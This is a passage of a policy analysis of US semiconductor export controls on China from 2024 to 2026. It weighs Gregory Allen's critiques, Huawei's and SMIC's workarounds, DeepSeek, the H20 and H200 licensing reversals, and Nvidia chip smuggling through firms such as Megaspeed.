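Allen called the new rules "undeniably stronger" than the October 2023 update, but thought their lateness and complexity would greatly reduce their effect. The Columbian, an American newspaper, reported that shares in the equipment makers Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA rose on the day the rules came out. This suggests only that the rules were milder than investors had feared, which is compatible with Allen's view that they were stricter than before.

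The memory stockpile is Allen's best evidence on timing. CXMT reportedly began buying equipment for HBM in February 2024, shortly after American commentators named HBM as a logical next target for controls. Reuters reported in late July that controls on HBM were likely. By 6 August, Reuters was reporting that Huawei, Baidu and Chinese start-ups were stockpiling Samsung's memory and had increased their purchases since early in the year (Dawn, *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs*, 2024).

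BIS then gave exporters until 31 December to comply. Schneider predicted planes full of HBM flying to China over the holidays, and he seems to have been right. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* estimates that Huawei built up 13 million stacks before the ban. That is enough for 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in the month between the announcement and the deadline, according to SemiAnalysis figures in The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*.

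These are one firm's estimates, but if they are roughly correct, more than half of the stockpile arrived in the final month. Allen blames the time Washington spent deliberating, but the larger loss came from a grace period that BIS granted after it had finished deliberating. Patel's explanation for the grace period was that Nvidia and Google no longer wanted HBM2E, so Samsung had few other customers for the stock it had already made. That explains why Samsung would want the extra month, but it also shows how valuable the month was to Huawei.

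Allen said Chinese chipmakers had also bought three to five years' worth of equipment, and that ASML's customers were struggling to install it as fast as it arrived. He saw pace as the underlying problem, because the United States had managed only one update a year while Chinese buyers and their lawyers looked for loopholes continuously. He concluded that "speedy, simple, and frequently updated" controls would work better than an elaborate policy that came too late.

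### CXMT, XMC and private rulings

The most conspicuous company missing from the Entity List was CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker and one of only two Chinese companies that Allen thought had a credible path to advanced HBM. He told Schneider it was "baffling" that Washington would stop China from buying foreign HBM yet exempt China's national champion.

The new limits on etching tools apply to every buyer in China, and the end-use controls still covered any CXMT factory making advanced DRAM, so it is too strong to call CXMT "exempt". But if CXMT had been added to the Entity List, sellers would have needed a licence for everything under American jurisdiction that it bought, and they could not have relied on its assurances about which products a machine was for.

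Allen's explanation is commercial. According to the trade publication DigiTimes, CXMT's capacity had grown from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, and Patel described it as Applied Materials' largest Chinese customer. Allen also cites an unconfirmed DigiTimes report that the Japanese government had argued forcefully against a listing. AI Frontiers states more firmly that Japan lobbied on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which relies on China for 45 percent of its revenue. The two explanations are compatible, since Japan was protecting the same kind of sales as the American companies. ChinaTalk's *Export Controls and HBM* put CXMT six to eight years behind its foreign competitors. Allen saw this gap as a reason to act before CXMT had the machines it needed.

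The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added XMC to the Entity List. XMC is Huawei's main partner for manufacturing high-bandwidth memory and a subsidiary of the memory maker YMTC. But *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) also makes XMC eligible for a new licence exception, Restricted Fabrication Facility, which lets suppliers sell it equipment for older chips without a licence. Suppliers have to notify BIS 45 days before each shipment, report the installation, and confirm every year that XMC is not using the equipment for advanced chips. BIS expected 306 advance notices a year, although XMC was the only company eligible at first.

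Allen compared the safeguards to locking the door after the thief has left. Industry sources had told him that YMTC's network used XMC to obtain American equipment after BIS listed YMTC in 2022, and he expected XMC to buy tools for older chips and later use them for HBM. He exaggerates when he suggests that XMC could acquire advanced equipment this way, because the exception leaves out the tools most useful for advanced chips. His argument is sounder for general-purpose machines, because the annual report might reveal that XMC had misused them, but they would already be in Wuhan. Allen acknowledges that XMC faced fewer restrictions before the December 2024 rules, but he is comparing its treatment with the much harsher treatment of its parent.

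He was also concerned about BIS's advisory opinions, which are rarely published. An exporter can request one to find out, for example, whether a particular factory makes advanced chips. BIS usually decides without the other departments that negotiate the rules. Industry sources told Allen that these opinions had greatly expanded legal equipment sales to China. One of the new red flags may make them more important. It concerns a factory making older chips that is physically connected to an advanced one, which lets wafers pass between the buildings. BIS directs a seller who wants to resolve this red flag to request an advisory opinion.

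### Proof and suspicion

Many of Huawei's chip factories were also missing from the Entity List. One person familiar with the situation told the Financial Times that some of the plants were not yet operating, so it was unclear whether they would make advanced chips. Patel objected that a factory buys its machines before it makes any chips, so a ban on equipment would come too late if the government waited to see what the factory made.

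Allen explained the disagreement by comparing two ways of handling suspected spies. A person accused of spying keeps all the rights of a citizen until a court convicts them, but they can lose their security clearance at once on suspicion alone, because waiting for proof could do too much harm. He called the first a law-enforcement approach and the second a counterintelligence approach, and said that BIS used only the first. He wanted BIS to treat export controls as a tool of foreign policy and act on suspicion. He also wanted more help from the intelligence agencies, which had done impressive work on export controls during the Cold War.

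BIS would not need a new law to do this. Officials can already list an organisation if specific facts give them reasonable cause to believe that it poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to American security. They listed XMC and several companies linked to Huawei on that ground. "Exclusively" is therefore wrong, but this strengthens Allen's complaint, because BIS could have listed the other Huawei plants and chose not to. His analogy also leaves out some of the harm from a mistaken listing, which takes sales away from American and allied suppliers and may lead their governments to resist the next one.

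### Whether to wait for allies

The government responded to the charge of slowness by saying that it needed other countries to cooperate. Raimondo said five days after the release that she had to make sure China could not "just buy this stuff" from Japan, South Korea or Europe. Dutch and Japanese equipment sales to China surged in 2023, before those countries had their own controls, which supports her argument. BIS also defended the complexity of the rules. It wanted to stop advanced production without disrupting the rest of the chip trade, and a targeted control needs more definitions and exceptions than a broad one.

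Schneider replied that the United States did not legally need anyone's agreement. It could apply the foreign direct product rule to every company that used American technology, and threaten violators with fines in the billions and removal from American stock exchanges. He thought chipmaking equipment was too complex for companies to design out the American parts, as satellite makers had once done to escape similar controls. In his view, the Biden administration was reluctant to use this leverage on allies.

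Allen took a position between the two. He agreed with the government that controls must be multilateral, or other countries will fill the gap. But he blamed the long negotiations among American agencies, companies and foreign governments for producing compromise rules that took a year to update. He wrote that allowing more time for consultation is itself a policy decision, "and not always the right one".

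The memory control gives Schneider some support. South Korea had no equivalent control, but BIS still applied the American one to Samsung and SK Hynix. Allen suggested that the South Korean government might prefer this arrangement for chipmaking equipment, because China would have less reason to retaliate against a country that was only obeying American law. BIS could perhaps have issued the HBM rule separately, months earlier, while it kept negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands over equipment.

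An American ban is harder to enforce on equipment, because existing machines need years of parts and servicing from their makers, and the Japanese and Dutch governments could refuse to help. Allen thought Japan might have told the US government that it would keep approving sales to CXMT whatever BIS did. Schneider's fines might have changed the companies' minds, but BIS would have had to impose them on the leading firms of two allies whose cooperation it still needed.

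## 2025 and 2026: what China still obtained and whether the controls worked

After the December 2024 rules, Allen described two large leaks in the controls in a March 2025 report for CSIS. Goods sold by TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, ended up with a company other than the buyer, and so did goods sold by American equipment makers.

### Huawei's dies from Taiwan

The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Government officials told Allen that TSMC had nevertheless made more than 2 million dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip that Huawei ordered through shell companies. (A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits.) They said Huawei now had all the dies. An unnamed Taiwanese official also told the New York Times that Huawei had ended up with the chips, though that account doesn't support the 2 million figure.

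Huawei's newer chip, the Ascend 910C, contains two of these dies, so the stock would be enough for 1 million 910Cs. However, industry sources told Allen that only about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging, which reduces the total to about 750,000. For comparison, Allen notes that Nvidia reportedly shipped 1 million H20s to China in 2024. SMIC would have needed all of its 7-nanometre capacity for about six months to make 2 million good dies at its production rate at the time.

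DeepSeek reportedly tested the 910C and found that it had about 60 percent of an H100's performance for running models but was unattractive for training them. DeepSeek also thought Huawei's software would take years to become a viable alternative to Nvidia's. Allen still saw a credible path to a cluster of a million Ascend chips, which DeepSeek could use to run models while it trained them on Nvidia chips.

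In January 2025, BIS had issued its "Foundry Rule," which in effect limits foreign production of the most powerful chips to approved designers. Allen hoped this would close the route permanently, but he warned that an approved company might be tempted to front for Huawei.

### American machines moved to SMIC

By December 2024, according to Allen's industry sources, SMIC had enough Dutch lithography machines, acquired before the Dutch controls of 2023, to process 85,000 advanced wafers a month. It was producing only about 20,000 a month at 7 nanometres because it was short of American tools for etching, deposition, inspection and metrology. These figures suggest that the October 2023 restrictions on Dutch lithography, which Allen had called "a big deal" for SMIC's expansion, came too late to matter much.

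His sources said SMIC got the missing tools from two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, and from a Huawei factory in Dongguan. The tools were subject to end-use and end-user controls. SiEn and Pensun told American suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nanometres, and denied any connection with Huawei. They bought more machines than they had customers for, and never used some of them. The parties negotiated a sale in late 2024 and completed it in early 2025. Moving the machines to SMIC required a new licence, but SMIC's use of American equipment to make 7-nanometre chips was already illegal, so the prospect of another violation was unlikely to deter it.

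This illustrates Allen's complaint about end-use controls better than the diversions he had reported earlier. An American supplier could have followed the rules and still equipped SMIC. A country-wide control would have made the original sales illegal, but suppliers would also have lost sales to factories that really make older chips.

### The Ascend production estimate

With the extra machines, SMIC expected to reach 50,000 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2025. Allen worked out what that would mean if Huawei's AI chips took all of the capacity:

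| Step | Monthly total |
|---|---|
| 7-nanometre wafers | 50,000 |
| Dies, at 80 per wafer | 4,000,000 |
| Fully working dies, at 20 percent | 800,000 |
| Ascend 910Cs, at two dies each | 400,000 |
| Ascend 910Cs that survive packaging, at 75 percent | 300,000 |

Allen estimated 400,000 a month and noted that packaging losses would lower the number. Including them gives 300,000 a month, or 3.6 million a year. He thought SMIC was unlikely to give all its capacity to Ascend chips, because it has other customers and Huawei also needs 7-nanometre chips for phones, laptops and telecoms equipment. He repeated this caveat in his House testimony, *DeepSeek* (2025). If Ascend chips took half the wafers, the total would be 1.8 million a year.

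The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that SMIC's yield had risen to about 40 percent. Allen's sources insisted that it was 20 percent, and he suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted partly working chips. When Nvidia moved to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020, about 41.5 percent of its chips were free of defects. A 40 percent yield would therefore mean that SMIC had roughly matched TSMC's early results despite a shortage of inspection tools.

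Memory is a bigger problem for the estimate. Each 910C needs eight HBM stacks, so packaging 400,000 chips a month would use 3.2 million stacks. SemiAnalysis estimated the stockpile at 13 million stacks, which would last four months at that rate, or less if Huawei also used up the TSMC dies. Allen's sources said Huawei had enough HBM for at least a year of its planned production. If both accounts are right, Huawei planned to make at most 1.6 million chips that year and would have needed more memory to exceed that.

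It is unclear whether SMIC reached its target, because neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes the relevant output and the evidence from 2026 is indirect. Imran Khalid, in *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026), reports that Huawei is building its own factories in Shenzhen and aims to start commercial 7-nanometre production there as early as 2026. This is consistent with Allen's forecast that China would make more chips at 7 nanometres but struggle to advance further. Allen told the Senate in December 2025 that SMIC had been stuck at 7 nanometres for years.

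Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) projects that, in a scenario with tight American controls, the computing power installed in the United States in 2030 will be 17 times what Chinese companies have if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only 5 times if it grows quickly. Allen predicted in March 2025 that China would have millions of Ascend chips within a year or two. The indirect evidence neither confirms nor refutes his prediction, and it is least conclusive about Chinese-made HBM, on which the higher chip totals depend.

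### Whether scarcity helped DeepSeek

DeepSeek trained V3 on only 2,048 H800s, and some commentators concluded that the controls had backfired. Angela Zhang, a law professor, argued that the United States had "inadvertently spurred" Chinese innovation by restricting China's access to chips. Allen accepts that Chinese companies concentrated on methods suited to the H800 because that was the most attractive research open to them. But he points out that every leading AI company was already trying to use computing power more efficiently, and that High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, was doing so before there were any controls. He cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that better algorithms and model designs were bringing a threefold improvement each year, and sees DeepSeek's results as a continuation of that trend.

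That is a good answer to the claim that scarcity made Chinese AI efficient in general, but it leaves open whether scarcity led to the particular techniques DeepSeek used to cope with slow connections between chips. Even if it did, DeepSeek published nearly all of its methods, so American companies could apply them to far more chips.

Allen also asks how much further China would have got with more chips. Liang, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In May 2025, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business called limited computing resources its most severe problem. DeepSeek suffered outages and had to stop accepting new users after its R1 model became popular in January 2025. It blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks it probably lacked the chips to serve the new users. His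 explanation is plausible, but he offers no direct evidence for it.

His argument about supply is weaker. Nvidia could sell every chip TSMC made for it, so he reasons that any chip kept out of China went to another customer, usually an American one. This reasoning cannot apply to the year when Nvidia was free to sell A800s and H800s to China. It also applies poorly to the H20, because each H20 used about as much manufacturing capacity as an H100, unless Nvidia made it from a die too flawed to sell as an H100.

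Liang's other claim, that the H800 forced Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power, is hard to reconcile with Allen's view that the chip put them at little disadvantage. Allen nevertheless repeated the claim to the Senate in 2025. If the disadvantage was small, V3 mainly shows that the October 2022 rule was too weak. But if Chinese companies needed four times the computing power, the rule was already holding them back considerably, and DeepSeek's engineers overcame much of that. Liang's complaint about bans is consistent with Allen's view, because BIS had also stopped H800 sales by July 2024.

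### Lost revenue and Chinese self-reliance

Nvidia has lobbied against the controls, arguing that they reduce the profits it can spend on research and encourage other countries to replace American technology. The Washington think tank ITIF made the same case in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* in the spring of 2025, after BIS restricted the H20. ITIF pointed to Nvidia's reported loss of $5.5 billion from that decision and argued that the American market alone is too small to support a globally competitive chip industry. It also cited Huawei's progress as evidence that the controls were accelerating Chinese competition. However, it called the H20 "comparable to the H100", when the H20 has only about 15 percent of the H100's processing power.

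ITIF still supports allied controls on the most advanced chipmaking equipment, because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." Allen also considers the equipment controls the most important, so his disagreement with ITIF is mainly about chips. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026), Allen's CSIS colleague Charles Wessner argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Wessner wants targeted restrictions together with sustained investment in American innovation. Allen had also written that controls could "at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts. Chatham House (2026) goes further, arguing that AI has outgrown a policy based on hardware.

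In his Senate testimony, Allen answered the critics by pointing to two industries, solar cells and electric cars, in which the United States did not use export controls to hold China back. China now dominates the production of solar cells and of the machines that make them. Naura, a leading Chinese equipment company, makes machines for both solar cells and computer chips. Tesla began a major push into Chinese manufacturing in 2018 and trained local suppliers, who now provide more than 95 percent of the parts for its Shanghai factory. Those suppliers also sell to Tesla's Chinese competitors, which have hired many of Tesla's early employees.

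These examples show that open trade does not reliably keep China dependent on American companies. They do not show that export controls have no effect on China's progress, nor does Allen claim this. He accepts that the controls increased China's desire to replace foreign equipment, but distinguishes this from its ability to do so. He interprets a 2024 Bernstein Research analysis as showing that China's progress in each part of the chip industry depends mainly on the market and the difficulty of the technology, rather than on how strictly the United States restricts it.

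Allen also asked the senators to imagine selling nuclear submarines to China. By the critics' logic, the sales would fund American research and weaken China's incentive to build its own submarines. He thinks China would instead buy as many as it could, copy them, and keep supporting its own shipyards. The comparison works better for chipmaking machines than for chips. A Chinese company that takes apart an Nvidia chip still needs a factory that can make it, and a customer that has built everything on Nvidia's software has a reason to keep buying from Nvidia.

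Allen argued that the controls mostly changed where equipment makers earned their revenue. ASML's chief financial officer told investors in July 2024 that the company forecasts sales from demand for wafers, wherever they are made. If China cannot make advanced chips, manufacturers elsewhere will buy the machines to make them. The same reasoning applies to Nvidia only as long as demand for its chips exceeds supply.

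### The H20 and H200 reversals

BIS began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025. In June, the United States agreed to allow licensed sales as part of a truce in which China would license exports of rare earths, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. Allen criticised the decision on his podcast that summer. Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Have Helped Nvidia Stay Ahead of Chinese, Researcher Says* quotes him as saying "all the best Chinese AI companies say: buying H20s would help".

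Allen also argued that the controls had protected Nvidia. Huawei launched its first 7-nanometre AI chip in 2019, before Nvidia had one, and Beijing was ordering government agencies to stop using foreign technology within three years. Washington then cut Huawei off from TSMC, so Huawei could not meet the demand. Allen said Nvidia should worry less about export controls, because "Chinese policy is so bad for your business." This is a strong argument for restricting Huawei's access to factories and equipment, but it does not follow that Nvidia benefits from a ban on its own sales. Nvidia could consistently support those restrictions and oppose the ban.

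On 8 December 2025, six days after Allen's Senate testimony, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to vetted Chinese customers (date from Kuo (2025), *Paul Triolo on Nvidia H200s, Chinese EUV Breakthroughs*). The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. It has the same processing power as the H800 but faster links, so Trump was allowing a better chip than the one BIS had blocked in October 2023. Allen argued against the decision in CSIS's *White House Greenlights H200 Exports, DOE Unveils Genesis Mission*.

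BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2026, and the next day Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff that works as a fee on the exports, as CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explains. Beijing then blocked H200 imports, which Allen discussed on his podcast in *The Future of Nvidia’s H200 in China*. China had reportedly banned purchases of other Nvidia chips in 2025. These decisions support Allen's view that Beijing wants to replace American technology whatever Washington allows. Critics can reply that Beijing could refuse the chips only because earlier controls had pushed Huawei to develop alternatives.

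### Restricted chips in China by December 2026

SemiAnalysis estimates in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) that restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that would be about 750,000 to 1 million chips. The eight smuggling networks that Allen cited in 2025 would have accounted for at least 20,000 to 40,000 of them.

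Public trade data offers some evidence of smuggling. China reports importing 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China. That gap alone does not prove smuggling, because legal goods that pass through Malaysia add to it: China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. The customs category also includes ordinary servers. Prices are stronger evidence, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers.

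Nanos and colleagues value this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If these are standard servers with eight AI chips each, that would be about 220,000 chips, between a fifth and a third of the headline estimate. The rest of that estimate depends on earlier years, other routes and SemiAnalysis's private data. Even so, $11 billion is more than Nvidia's total disclosed sales to China in the last year of legal A800 and H800 sales. Smuggling on that scale is also hard to reconcile with Chatham House's argument, since Chinese buyers evidently still value American hardware highly.

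The best-documented case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials were investigating for supplying Chinese customers. Chris McGuire recounts its history, partly from New York Times reporting, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). In November 2023, three weeks after BIS blocked sales to companies with headquarters in China, a newly formed Singapore company took over Megaspeed. Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider four days later. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from Alibaba and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips without a licence, because on paper it was not Chinese. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but it kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers.

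BIS changed the rules on 16 November 2026. It now requires a licence for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also barred Chinese companies from renting large quantities of the chips they may not buy, three years after asking the public how to handle remote access. The new rules also restore the limits on shell companies that order chips from TSMC and Samsung. Allen's hope that the Foundry Rule would end Huawei's access to TSMC had depended on enforcement, but according to McGuire, the government had not been fully enforcing the earlier limits. A week after the rule change, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List.

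Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said he had probably become aware around 2025 that some chips might be reaching China illegally, although The Information had reported on the eight networks in mid-2024. He denied knowing at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and said he could not be held accountable for whom his customers sold to. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but he gave no figure. McGuire sees "a massive compliance failure" at Nvidia even if investigators find that it did not know. In an NPR interview the day before the hearing, Allen explained how advanced American chips in China could threaten American military superiority (Martin and Al-Waheidi 2026: *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert*).

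In Rhodium Group's scenarios, the computing power installed in the United States in 2027 would be six times what Chinese companies can use, or twelve times if Washington enforced its controls on smuggling and remote access and withdrew the H200 licences. Assuming the American total stayed about the same, roughly half of the computing power available to Chinese companies that year would come through channels that Washington could still close.
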